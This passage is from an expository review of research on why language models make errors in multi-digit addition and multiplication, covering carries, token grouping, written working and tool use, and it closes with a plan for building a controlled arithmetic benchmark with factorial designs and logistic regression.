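A rough estimate usually gives the leading digit. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 = 240,000, which is enough to show that the product, 232,064, begins with a 2. The difficult cases, like the square above, are products close to a point where the leading digit changes.

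The weakness at the last digit is stranger, especially since supplying the earlier digits helps even though the calculation doesn't need them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model can detect that its answer is already wrong, and then continues it as a wrong answer. Part of the failure is simply that the models get the answer's length wrong. For 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the six-digit answer after five digits. With two-digit factors, where the answer is short, the three models chose the right last digit 52% to 78% of the time.

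In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of three- to five-digit numbers, with spaces separating the digits. After this training, both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing, particularly for longer factors.

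To explain this U-shaped pattern, Deng and colleagues measured how well each answer digit can be predicted from only a few digits of the factors. They set all the other digits to zero, multiplied the resulting numbers and checked whether the answer digit was still correct. In 27 × 38, the 7 and the 8 determine the final 6. The leading digits narrow down the start of the answer. No small set of digits predicts the middle digits well, because they depend on several digit products and a large carry.

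Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn shortcuts, starting with those that need the fewest digits, and never learn the method of multiplication. The U shape alone doesn't establish that. A model gradually learning the real method would probably also master the outer digits first, since they take less work. More recent experiments with networks trained from scratch show this.

### Why the middle digits are hard to learn

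In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They reversed the digits of every number, so the network wrote the units digit first and could use each digit to work out the next. It still got less than 1% of new products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. If errors were spread evenly and independently across the eight digits, 81% accuracy per digit would make about 18% of whole products correct.

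The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way, so the first network's small size wasn't the cause. The usual conflict between writing order and carrying direction wasn't the cause either, because these networks wrote the units digit first.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network of the same size with the intermediate steps of long multiplication written out, and removed a few more of those steps in each round of training. By the end, the training examples contained only the factors and the answer, and the network got every test product right. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collected the stored products needed for each answer digit.

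A network trained only on answers has to learn this arrangement without any feedback on the separate steps. To test whether the missing feedback was the obstacle, Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict the full column sum for each digit as it wrote that digit. For 99 × 99, those sums are 81, 170, 98 and 9. With this extra feedback, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps.

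The network also learned the outer digits before the inner ones, so the U shape appeared even though the network went on to master these problems. It learned the hundred-thousands digit last, although that column has a load of only two and the thousands column has the largest load, four. Column load therefore doesn't fully determine which digit is hardest. A digit also depends on the carries from every column to its right, and the hundred-thousands digit depends on many of these carries but is too far right for a rough estimate of the product to determine it.

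Bai and colleagues describe multiplication as a long-range dependency problem, because a digit of the product can depend on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this distance comes from writing the factors in a line. Wei instead arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updated each cell from its immediate neighbours, moving the digit products into their columns and passing on the carries. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long.

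This is strong evidence that each step of multiplication is simple and local, but weaker evidence about why language models fail, because Wei's setup removes much of their task. The grid already contains every digit product in place, training gives feedback on each step, and the number of updates grows with the length of the factors. A language model that answers immediately has to find the digit products itself and has a fixed number of layers for each token. Wei gave the same grid to five other designs, including standard language-model architectures. They learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

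Shen and colleagues kept an ordinary language-model design and changed only how they wrote the problems. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 300,000 multiplications with factors of up to five digits. In one version, they added leading zeros so that every factor had five digits and every product had ten. In another, they reversed the digits of the product. These are the results for two five-digit factors:

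| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% |
| Product reversed | 2% |
| Leading zeros | 59% |
| Leading zeros and product reversed | 100% |

The leading zeros make many problems longer without changing the number of nonzero digit products. They help because each place value always appears at the same position, so the network can apply what it learns from short factors to longer ones. In Shintani's addition experiment, leading zeros hurt performance because they shifted the digits to unfamiliar positions.

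With both changes and training on factors of up to 15 digits, the network wrote the products of two 12-digit numbers directly with essentially perfect accuracy. Each of those problems has 144 digit products, nine times as many as the 4 × 4-digit problems on which GPT-4 scored 6%. Accuracy fell to 84% for two 15-digit factors. Problems can be ranked by difficulty for a particular model using their number of digit products, but the number at which that model starts to fail depends heavily on how it learned to multiply.

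## Written working, longer reasoning and calculators

According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones unless they can write out steps. When allowed to write out steps, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes in Mohsenvand's tests on multiplying numbers with up to 20 digits. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit products, compared with 25 for two five-digit numbers. Mohsenvand tested newer models, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that written working changes what makes a problem hard.

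### What a written step changes

To answer 4445 + 5555 = 10,000 directly, a model has to trace a carry from the units through three more columns before it writes the first digit. In written working it can start at the other end:

- Units: 5 + 5 = 10, write 0 and carry 1
- Tens: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1
- Hundreds: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1
- Thousands: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 10

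When the model writes the last line, the carry that began three columns away appears as a 1 in the line just above. The sum 5678 + 6789 has no cascade but takes the same four lines, so the two sums should be about equally hard for a model that works this way.

The same approach works for multiplication. Bai and colleagues point out that a column's full sum contains everything the later columns need from it. In 99 × 99, the tens column sums to 170, which gives the answer digit 0 and the carry 17, so once the model has written 170, it no longer needs the units column.

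Writing a number down also corrects small errors, as Raju and Netrapalli point out, because the model has to choose one definite token at each step. Suppose the correct carry is 1. If the network's internal estimate is 0.9 and it writes 1, the next step starts from the exact value. But if the estimate is 0.4 and it writes 0, later steps will build on that mistake.

Written working makes the calculation longer. A 20-digit addition takes 20 lines, and on each line the model has to look up two operand digits and a carry. It then has to copy out an answer of 20 or 21 digits in the opposite order from the working. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. The number of steps depends on the number of columns, however the carries are arranged, so digit count should be a better guide to the relative difficulty of written additions than of sums answered at once. For long multiplication, the number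 of steps depends mainly on the number of digit products.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit this expectation. Its errors on ordinary addition followed no regular curve, even though it could reason before answering. Raju and Netrapalli then told it to split each number into a list of digits, process the lists in a set way and write out every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" to make the model less likely to use methods it had already learned. Under these instructions, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

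### How much written working helped Olmo

Dalton gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct each of his 384 standard sums twice, once asking for just the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. He compared only the sums for which both replies finished within 2,048 tokens:

| Training stage | Sums compared | Answer only | Written working | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
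| Earliest (supervised) | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 58 | 39 |
| Middle | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | 32 | 40 |
| Finished | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | 32 | 14 |

Only the finished model's gain is statistically significant (p = 0.034 after correction for the three comparisons). On the 290 sums for which both models finished both replies, written working added 6.2 points for the finished model and 2.4 for the earliest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 9.7 points, which includes zero, so this doesn't show that the finished model benefits more than the earliest one.

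The models also got many problems wrong with written working that they got right without it. The effect was clearest on easy sums. In a separate set of 64 two-digit and 36 four-digit sums, the earliest model got 99 right when it answered directly, but its written working led to the right answer on only 90. The finished model got 98 right directly and 97 with written working.

In ten of these sums, the earliest model's working ended in a wrong answer, although both models answered correctly without any working. Dalton gave both models the complete faulty working and let them write the final answer. The earliest model repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The finished model repeated it seven times and gave the correct answer three times. A model may therefore follow a mistake in written working even when it can answer the sum correctly without any.

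### Working that never finishes

The comparison leaves out sums for which either reply reached the limit before it was complete, a common kind of failure. At six digits, the finished model completed both replies for 63 of the 128 sums, compared with 127 for the earliest model. Written working alone also reached the limit in another of Dalton's datasets, which he balanced by carry count. The finished model completed its working for all 128 two-digit sums, 80 of the 128 four-digit sums and 33 of the 128 six-digit sums. The earliest model completed its working for all 384.

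The limit allows more than 340 tokens per column of a six-digit sum, while a line of working needs perhaps 20. Dalton reports that the finished model's output often degenerated and stopped making progress, and sometimes didn't end even with a very large token allowance. Longer sums clearly made this more common, but the number of carries or columns can't directly explain it.

These exclusions could reverse the ranking of the models. With written working, the finished model got 271 of its 291 retained sums right (93.1%). If it failed on all 93 excluded sums, its accuracy would be 71%, below the earliest model's 84%. The true figure is probably higher, since some sums may have been excluded only because the answer-only reply was unfinished. Still, the 93.1% applies only when the model finishes, and a user would also have to count its unfinished replies.

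Models can be less accurate when stopped partway through their working than when asked for the answer before they start. Dalton cut off completed working at various points and asked for the answer immediately. On sums whose working ended correctly, models could often give the right answer before the first step, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the working began and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs had reached a correct answer that stayed correct from then on. An unfinished calculation contains many intermediate numbers, and the model may give one of those instead of the sum.

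### Do models use the carries they write?

A model could write out carries without using them. To test this, Dalton blocked the trained model's attention to selected statements in its working while it wrote the rest. Blocking the statement that added a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. The preceding statement usually contained the same carry, so the model could still get it from there.

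When Dalton blocked both statements, the share of fully correct answers fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Blocking a random pair lowered it only to 78.6%. For the earliest model, the share fell from 92.9% to 57.1% with both statements blocked and to 89.3% with a random pair blocked. This is reasonably good evidence that the models rely on written carries, but blocking both statements also changed digits in other columns and made some replies run on, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop.

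The sample was also small. Dalton describes 51 problems, but all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 28 and none to whole numbers out of 51. If only 28 problems were used, the finished model would have answered 15 correctly with the carry pair blocked and 22 with the random pair blocked.

### Errors in finding the right digit

Written steps make each calculation easier, but long working contains many similar digits, and the model has to find the right ones. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in the written working of four small open models. They used seven tasks, including multi-digit multiplication, and made the problems longer without requiring any new skill.

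As the number of steps grew, one or two types of error per task accounted for most of the failures. The share of problems that failed for other reasons changed little. In one task, which required tracking 50 actions by named people, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. One of the multiplication errors in the study is splitting a number into its digits incorrectly. A model can make this error even if it multiplies single digits correctly and handles every carry correctly.

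Li and colleagues also found that the correct token was often still available inside the network. Switching off a single attention head, a component that moves information between places in the text, could often restore the correct output. When they knew where each error occurred, this correction raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%. An automatic version that had to detect likely errors itself gained 6.8 points. Many of these failures therefore seem to come from interference between competing pieces of information rather than a missing skill.

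Raju and Netrapalli reached a similar view from tasks with little or no arithmetic. Accuracy fell with length even when models only had to reverse a list. It also fell with length on a puzzle about moving disks between towers, although the prompt gave the rule for choosing each move.

In another of their tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies its current number by one listed number and adds another, with every value kept between −9 and 9. Their fitted curve gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an accuracy of about 99% after 50 steps and 82% after 100. If each step had the same independent risk of error, 99% at 50 steps would mean about 98% at 100. The extra steps therefore seem to make every step less reliable, as well as adding chances to fail.

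Binary addition also suggests that carries matter less in written working. All three reasoning models that Raju and Netrapalli tested did worse on binary sums than on decimal sums of the same length. In long random sums, half of the columns carry in either base, so the number of carries can't explain the difference. Cascades are much more common in binary, but they should matter little if the model writes down each carry. A more likely reason is that the right column is harder to find in a long row of zeros and ones, although models have also had less training on binary.

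If models lose track of columns, labels should help. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each factor into a polynomial, in which the power of x marks the place value. For 47 × 36, that gives

(4x + 7)(3x + 6) = 12x² + 45x + 42

Setting x to 10 gives 1,200 + 450 + 42 = 1,692. When multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, Flash was more accurate with this prompt than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

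They attribute the improvement to the labels, but the polynomial method also postpones every carry until the end, which might explain it instead. The numbers 12, 45 and 42 are raw column sums, which the model can calculate in any order. To separate the two explanations, one could add labels to ordinary long multiplication and keep the carries where they are.

### Longer reasoning and the number of steps

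Models differ enormously in how many steps they can carry out in a row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured this with a deliberately simple task and counted the steps a model could complete in a single turn:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Models that don't reason before answering struggled to complete more than a few steps in a turn unless they could write them out. These step counts don't convert directly to digit counts, because adding one column may take several steps.

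Longer working doesn't always improve accuracy. *Through the Valley* (2025) trained small language models on long worked solutions and tested them on arithmetic problems with a fixed number of simple steps. After training on 8,000 solutions, most models wrote much longer answers and became significantly less accurate. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data, and the models trained on 64,000 solutions gave more disciplined answers. Since the number of steps needed never changed, the extra text itself probably gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

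Accuracy also doesn't have to fall as the number of steps grows. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of tool use, small networks trained on worked column additions of up to five digits learned to add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. These were Mamba and LSTM networks, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. They were trained on specific procedures, whereas a general language model has to choose a method and keep to it.

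### Which reasoning settings did the long-sum tests use?

Bie and colleagues report no reasoning setting or token allowance for the models they tested on sums of up to 100 digits. They told the models to give only the answer, but GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models can reason before they reply. The results therefore fall somewhere between a test of immediate answers and a test of written working, and the balance may differ by model.

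GPT-5 probably didn't work through every column. It could complete 2,176 steps in a row on the simple task, while a 100-digit addition has only 100 columns. Its accuracy also rose at every third length. If it had copied out the operands one digit at a time and then added them in columns, how the digits were originally grouped into tokens should have mattered only during the copying. This evidence is indirect, since the two tasks differ and copying can itself go wrong, but it suggests that the test by Bie and colleagues understates what GPT-5 can add when it writes out its working.

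Results for long multiplication also vary between tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, frontier models stayed above 50% on multiplications of up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four, and every model failed at 15. Mohsenvand's three best models had no trouble at 20 digits. He tested later models and let them write up to 32,768 tokens. That is about 80 tokens for each of the 400 digit products in a 20-digit multiplication, but only about 33 for each column of a 1,000-digit sum. A model that wrote a full sentence for every column could run out of tokens without making a mistake, so a failure at 1,000 digits may reflect how concisely a model writes.

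### Rewriting the digits

Some written steps help even though they involve no arithmetic. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 examples that repeated the problem with commas before answering, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost with left grouping. More examples helped more, because the model then followed the format more often.

The repetition only replaces the operand tokens with ones that line up. It contains no carries or column sums, and the model still has to write the answer from left to right. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model can convert between the two groupings in writing but doesn't do so within a forward pass. Left grouping is therefore mainly a problem when the model has to answer immediately. If it can rewrite the numbers first, the drawbacks are a few more tokens and the risk of a copying error.

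Writing the digits of an answer in a different order is much harder for a model that hasn't practised it. The earliest Olmo model scored 22.7% when Dalton asked for the last digit first. Half of those attempts allowed written working, so even if every direct answer had been wrong, accuracy with working could have been at most about 45%, compared with 84.1% in the usual order.

A model that writes out its working can find the sum in the usual way and then copy it backwards, so much of the failure may come from the copying. Reversing a number is especially hard if one token holds several digits. To turn 402 into 204, the model has to identify the digits in the token and produce a different token.

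Training can remove this disadvantage, but Dalton's prompt gave Olmo no such practice. According to Singh and Strouse, Lee and colleagues found in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) that models learn a simpler method and add more accurately if they write the answer in reverse. Shen and colleagues found the same for multiplication when they combined reversed answers with leading zeros.

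### Running code

A calculator removes carries and digit products from the model's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when Bie and colleagues let it run code, but it still made mistakes, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it copied the result incorrectly.

Suppose a model runs code on a share u of the sums, copies the numbers correctly with probability k, and gets a share a of the remaining sums right by itself. Its overall accuracy is then

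uk + (1 − u)a

For example, suppose a model runs code on 95% of problems (u = 0.95), answers 99% of those correctly (k = 0.99), and answers 40% of the rest correctly (a = 0.4). Its overall accuracy is about 96%. Improving its own arithmetic from 40% to 80% would raise that to about 98%, while running code every time would raise it to 99%.

Digit count can still matter when a model adds with a script, because longer numbers give it more digits to copy. To add two 100-digit numbers, the model has to write 200 digits into the script and copy another 100 or 101 into its answer. Token boundaries might affect how reliably it copies them. The arrangement of carries should make no difference unless the model skips the tool and does the sum itself.

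## Designing an arithmetic test that separates the causes

Random operands can't separate the effects of length, carries and borderline columns, so we choose what each column does before filling in the digits. The design below uses answer-only prompts, with code and hidden reasoning switched off where possible, because writing out every carry changes what makes a problem hard for the model.

### Building a sum column by column

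To build a sum, we decide whether each column carries by itself (a raw sum of 10 or more), passes a carry on (9) or stops it (8 or less), and then draw digits that fit. Suppose we want six columns that, from the units leftwards, carry, pass, stop, carry, stop and stop:

| | Hundred-thousands | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Stops | Stops | Carries | Stops | Passes | Carries |
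| Digits drawn | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 8, 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 6 |
| Raw column sum | 6 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Incoming carry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit written | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

This gives 418,247 + 234,356 = 652,603, with three carries and a cascade through the tens column. The program should choose each suitable pair of digits with equal probability. If it picked a raw sum first and then the digits, 9 + 9 would appear far too often, because only one pair adds up to 18 while nine pairs add up to 10. It should draw the leading digits from 1 to 9 so that neither number starts with a zero.

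The three types don't fully control the number of borderline columns, since a raw sum of 8 or 10 may or may not be borderline. For that, we work from right to left and choose the full sum of each column. The incoming carry is already known at each step, so we can look up which raw sums to use:

| Wanted | Full sum | Raw sum without an incoming carry | Raw sum with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, not borderline | 8 or less | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 |
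| No carry, borderline | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Carry, borderline | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Carry, not borderline | 11 or more | 11 to 18 | 10 to 18 |

Every entry has at least one raw sum, even in the leading column, so any arrangement of carries can be combined with any arrangement of borderline columns. The two measures rise together in random addition problems, but they are easy to separate in constructed ones.

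The program should save details of the carries along with each question and answer. Dalton records the carry into and out of every column, the number and positions of the carries, and the longest run of carries. The longest cascade, the borderline columns and the carry potential at each column are also worth recording, and all can be computed from the operands.

### A factorial plan

A factorial plan tests every combination of a few chosen settings. Two levels of each are enough to start with:

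| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Digits per operand | 8 | 14 |
| Columns that carry | 3 | 6 |
| Borderline columns | 1 | 4 |
| Length of the answer | Same as the operands | One digit longer |
| Token grouping | Plain digits | Commas |

The first four factors give 16 kinds of sum. The model gets each sum once without commas and once with them, which makes 32 conditions.

Lengths 8 and 14 both leave a remainder of two when divided by three. For a model that groups digits from the left, every plain operand therefore ends in a two-digit token, so the effect of length isn't confused with GPT-5's three-digit cycle. Lengths 9 and 12 would be poor for testing grouping, because commas wouldn't change how the digits are grouped.

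The plan has to respect several limits that arithmetic imposes:

- A sum without carries can't have an answer longer than its operands, and a sum in which every column carries must have one.
- Carries can't outnumber columns, so ten carries would fit the 14-digit sums but not the 8-digit ones.
- Six carries in eight columns can't all be isolated. The two remaining columns split them into at most three runs, so at least one run has two or more carries.
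- A cascade through three columns needs at least four carries and three borderline columns.
- Whether the tokens of the answer line up with those of the operands can't be a separate factor, because answer length and grouping together determine it.

If a model reads one digit per token, commas add separators without changing how the digits are grouped into tokens, so any change in accuracy shows how well the model handles commas.

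Carry count and digit count can be varied independently, but the same number of carries is denser in a shorter sum. Six carries take up most of the columns in an 8-digit sum and less than half in a 14-digit one, and they tend to form longer chains in the shorter sum. If the high carry count hurts accuracy more at 8 digits than at 14, chain length may be the reason, and the recorded chain lengths would help to check this.

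### A matched set of additions

The factorial plan estimates average effects over many kinds of sum. A matched set makes a narrower comparison in which almost everything stays fixed. Each of these sums has six-digit operands, a six-digit answer and carries from the units, hundreds and ten-thousands columns:

| Sum | Raw column sums | Carries | Borderline columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471,826 + 253,637 = 725,463 | 6, 12, 4, 14, 5, 13 | 3 | 0 |
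| 471,826 + 257,234 = 729,060 | 6, 12, 8, 10, 5, 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 471,826 + 437,264 = 909,090 | 8, 10, 8, 10, 8, 10 | 3 | 6 |

If digit count or carry count determined difficulty, a model would do equally well on all three. The accounts of carry errors described earlier make different predictions. Here the independent account uses a 4.5% risk at each borderline column, and the noise account uses σ = 0.05:

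| Borderline columns | One-digit lookahead | Independent close carries | Noise in the carry potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% | 43% |
| 6 | 100% | 76% | 42% |

One-digit lookahead predicts no errors because no column has a raw sum of 9. The noise account predicts a sharp drop and then almost no further change. Most of the error risk it predicts comes from the units column, where the digits add to exactly 10 in both harder sums. The predicted percentages depend on the values chosen for the risk and σ, so the pattern across the three rows is more informative than any one percentage.

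One set is not enough to judge a model, since a single familiar or awkward equation could decide the result. The program should draw new digits for each set and vary the positions of the carries and borderline columns, because a model may handle the last digits of a sum better than the middle ones.

The answer 909,090 shows a problem with this comparison. A borderline column always writes a 9 or a 0, so sums with many borderline columns have answers full of nines and zeros. Other columns write those digits only when they hold 0 + 0 without an incoming carry or 9 + 9 with one, so the digits are hard to balance. The factorial plan reduces the problem by making at most half of the columns borderline. We can also compare borderline columns whose raw sum is 9 with those whose raw sum is 8 or 10, since both kinds write the same digits. That comparison tests the lookahead rule directly, but it doesn't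 show whether borderline columns are harder than others.

### Multiplications with the same number of digits

For multiplication, we can hold the lengths of both factors fixed and replace some of the digits with zeros. The templates that Balter and colleagues use include trailing zeros, as in V00 and VV0, which a model can set aside and add back at the end. Zeros in the middle don't allow that shortcut:

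| Problem | Nonzero digits | Nonzero digit products | Arithmetic load C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 628 = 217,916 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| 317 × 618 = 195,906 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| 307 × 628 = 192,796 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 307 × 608 = 186,656 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

All four problems have the same first and last digits in each factor, and every answer has six digits. If difficulty depended only on length, the problems should be equally hard for a language model.

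The second row is included because zeros both remove digit products and shrink the carries, which makes the remaining work easier. Replacing the middle digits with ones keeps all nine products but makes five of them trivial. If a model does as well on problems like 317 × 618 as on those like 307 × 608, the difficulty of the individual multiplications probably matters more than the number of products. If it does as badly as on problems like 347 × 628, the more likely cause is having to combine nine products.

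A second comparison can test the effect of how the digit products are arranged. 3,047 × 6,028 = 18,367,316 and 3,047 × 6,208 = 18,915,776 have the same number of digits, nonzero digits and nonzero digit products. In the first, three columns each receive two nonzero products. In the second, one column receives three and no other column receives more than one. The second problem should be harder if difficulty depends on the largest number of products in any one column, and the first should be harder if it depends on how many columns have overlapping products. Qiu and colleagues didn't test multipliers for which these two measures give opposite predictions.

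A three-digit factor whose only zero is in the middle can take 81 values, which gives 3,321 pairs if we ignore the order of the factors, enough for a proper sample. The same patterns extend to longer factors for testing strong models.

### What existing generators can set

Ready-made generators save work, but their documented difficulty settings mostly control the size and number of the operands. *Reasoning Gym* is a library of more than 100 problem generators with automatic checkers, made mainly for training models by reinforcement learning. It includes generators for sums (chain_sum), decimal sums (decimal_chain_sum) and products (products). Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, divide the library's settings into difficulty parameters, structural parameters and stylistic parameters. They publish an easy and a hard configuration for the tasks they tested, including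 these:

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple equations | 2 to 4 terms, values from 1 to 100 | 3 to 10 terms, values from 10 to 10,000 |
| Polynomial multiplication | 2 or 3 polynomials, values from 1 to 100 | 3 to 6 polynomials, values from 10 to 10,000 |
| Base conversion | Values from 0 to 1,000 | Values from 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Complex arithmetic | Parts from −10 to 10 | Parts from −100 to 100 |

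None of these settings controls carries. In the first two tasks, the hard version changes both the size of the values and the number of terms or polynomials, so it is unclear which change caused a drop in accuracy. A user can avoid this by changing one parameter at a time.

An arithmetic test should treat number format as a possible cause of difficulty, because writing numbers with commas made GPT-3.5 much more accurate. Stojanovski and colleagues classify number formats as stylistic parameters, which they define as changing a problem's presentation without affecting its difficulty. That is a reasonable rule for people, but GPT-3.5's results show that it doesn't always hold for language models.

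DeepMind's Mathematics dataset groups its training problems into broad difficulty levels, which don't specify how many carries or borderline columns a problem has. According to *math dataset*, a script for loading the dataset, the levels are easy, medium and hard, and the modules include one for addition or subtraction and one for multiplication. *Maths*, a copy of the dataset's documentation, says the three levels allow training on a curriculum, from easier problems to harder ones. The released version has 2 million question-and-answer pairs per module, with at most 160 characters in a question and 30 in an answer, so it has no sums with answers longer than 30 digits.

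We can still use either source by computing those features from the operands and keeping the problems that fit. This works well for common patterns. About one random eight-digit sum in 440 has a cascade through three or more columns, so finding 290 of them takes about 130,000 sums. Finding 290 random 14-digit sums with a cascade through six or more columns would take about 80 million, so constructing those directly is much easier.

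### Comparing the measures

Once the model has answered, a logistic regression can estimate how much each feature matters. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the full model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂K + b₃B + b₄L + b₅G + b₆LG

D is the digit count, K the carry count and B the number of borderline columns. L is 1 if the answer is longer than the operands, and G is 1 if the numbers have commas. The product LG is included because commas should help a left-grouping language model most when the answer is longer. The simpler model keeps only b₀ + b₁D.

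The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If b₃ were −0.3, each extra borderline column would multiply those odds by 0.74. One extra column would lower an 80% chance of a correct answer to about 75%.

The full model has more coefficients, so it will nearly always fit the data used to estimate it better than a smaller model does. A fair comparison uses problems left out of the fitting. All versions of a sum, including those with commas or swapped operands, have to go into the same part of the data. Balter and colleagues take a similar precaution with a set of problems that favour particular methods of multiplication. They count a × b and b × a as one problem, then use 70% of the problems for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

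A suitable score is the log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the regression gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Suppose a language model gets 90% of eight-digit sums right when they have one borderline column and 60% when they have four, and the test has equal numbers of each. A regression that uses only the digit count would predict 75% for every sum and have a log loss of 0.562. One that also uses the number of borderline columns could reach 0.499. With 200 held-out sums, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.024, so the improvement of 0.063 would be fairly convincing.

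The factorial plan puts digit count at a disadvantage because it breaks the link between length and everything that usually grows with it. Both regressions should therefore also be tested on ordinary random sums. Digit count may predict the results almost as well there, even if it has little effect of its own. It would then help estimate how hard a random sum is without explaining much about what causes the errors.

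The logistic curve is only one possible shape. If a model fails independently at each borderline column, ln P falls linearly as B rises. Balter and colleagues point out that a regression on ln P would match the assumption of independent errors, and they call the logistic curve a convenient choice. Fitting both would show whether the ranking of the features depends on the shape of the curve.

We should fit a separate regression for each model and compare the results by tokenizer. If commas help a model with three-digit tokens by 15 points and hurt one with single-digit tokens by 5, a pooled regression would estimate a benefit of about 5 points, which is wrong for both models. Separate regressions can also include features that only make sense for one tokenizer, such as the number of carries that cross a token boundary. Differences between models could still come from their training rather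 than their tokenizers, so comparisons within each model are stronger evidence.

Overall accuracy depends on how we weight each kind of problem. For six-digit sums at the middle training stage of Olmo, Dalton reports an average of 55% if each chain length counts equally and 60.4% if each answer does. Reporting accuracy separately for every condition avoids having to choose a weighting.

### How many problems to use

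Suppose we want to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of problems needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 problems per group. The problems have to be different, because asking 29 problems ten times each would measure the model's accuracy on those 29 very precisely but reveal much less about its accuracy on others.

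The factorial plan needs only 37 sums of each kind, rather than 290, because every sum counts towards every comparison. Each factor splits the 16 kinds into two groups of eight, so there are 296 sums in each group and 592 in total. Holding back 30% of the data for the comparison of regressions raises the total to about 850. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many sums for an effect of the same size.

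Testing the same sums with and without commas takes fewer problems than using different sums for each format. McNemar's test compares the two formats using the sums that were answered correctly in only one of them. Dalton used this test to compare direct answers with written working. If adding commas changes 15% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 155 sums are enough to detect the 10-point gain.

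### Ways the test can mislead

Short problems are the most likely to be memorized. The search of Olmo's post-training data found 76 of Dalton's 98 two-digit equations but almost none of the longer ones. Using at least six digits and discarding duplicates removes most of the risk, except for well-known sums like 999,999 + 1. We can also rewrite an equation without changing its result or its carries, as Dalton did. For example, swapping the tens digits turns 147 + 255 into 157 + 245. If a model gets the original right much more often than the rewritten versions, it has probably memorized the original.

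Dropping unfinished answers can hide an effect. Suppose a model finishes 90% of the sums with few carries and 70% of those with many, and gets 90% of the finished ones right in both groups. If we drop the unfinished answers, carries seem to make no difference, but if we count them as failures, accuracy is 81% with few carries and 63% with many. The results should list right, wrong and unfinished answers separately, and the test should not replace unfinished problems with new ones.

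The rule for finding the answer in a reply also affects the score. When a reply contains several numbers, Bie and colleagues grade the one with the smallest edit distance from the correct sum. This gives credit to a model that lists both the correct sum and a wrong one, and it can make errors look smaller than they are in the model's final answer. A stricter test would ask for a single number and grade the last one in the reply. Keeping the full replies lets others apply either rule.

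Unfamiliar separators can lower accuracy by themselves, as Dalton's vertical bars may have done. Commas are safer because people use them in ordinary text. A model with single-digit tokens can serve as a control. If commas help that model too, part of their benefit must come from something other than grouping. Every format should use the same sums, so that easier numbers can't explain a difference between formats.

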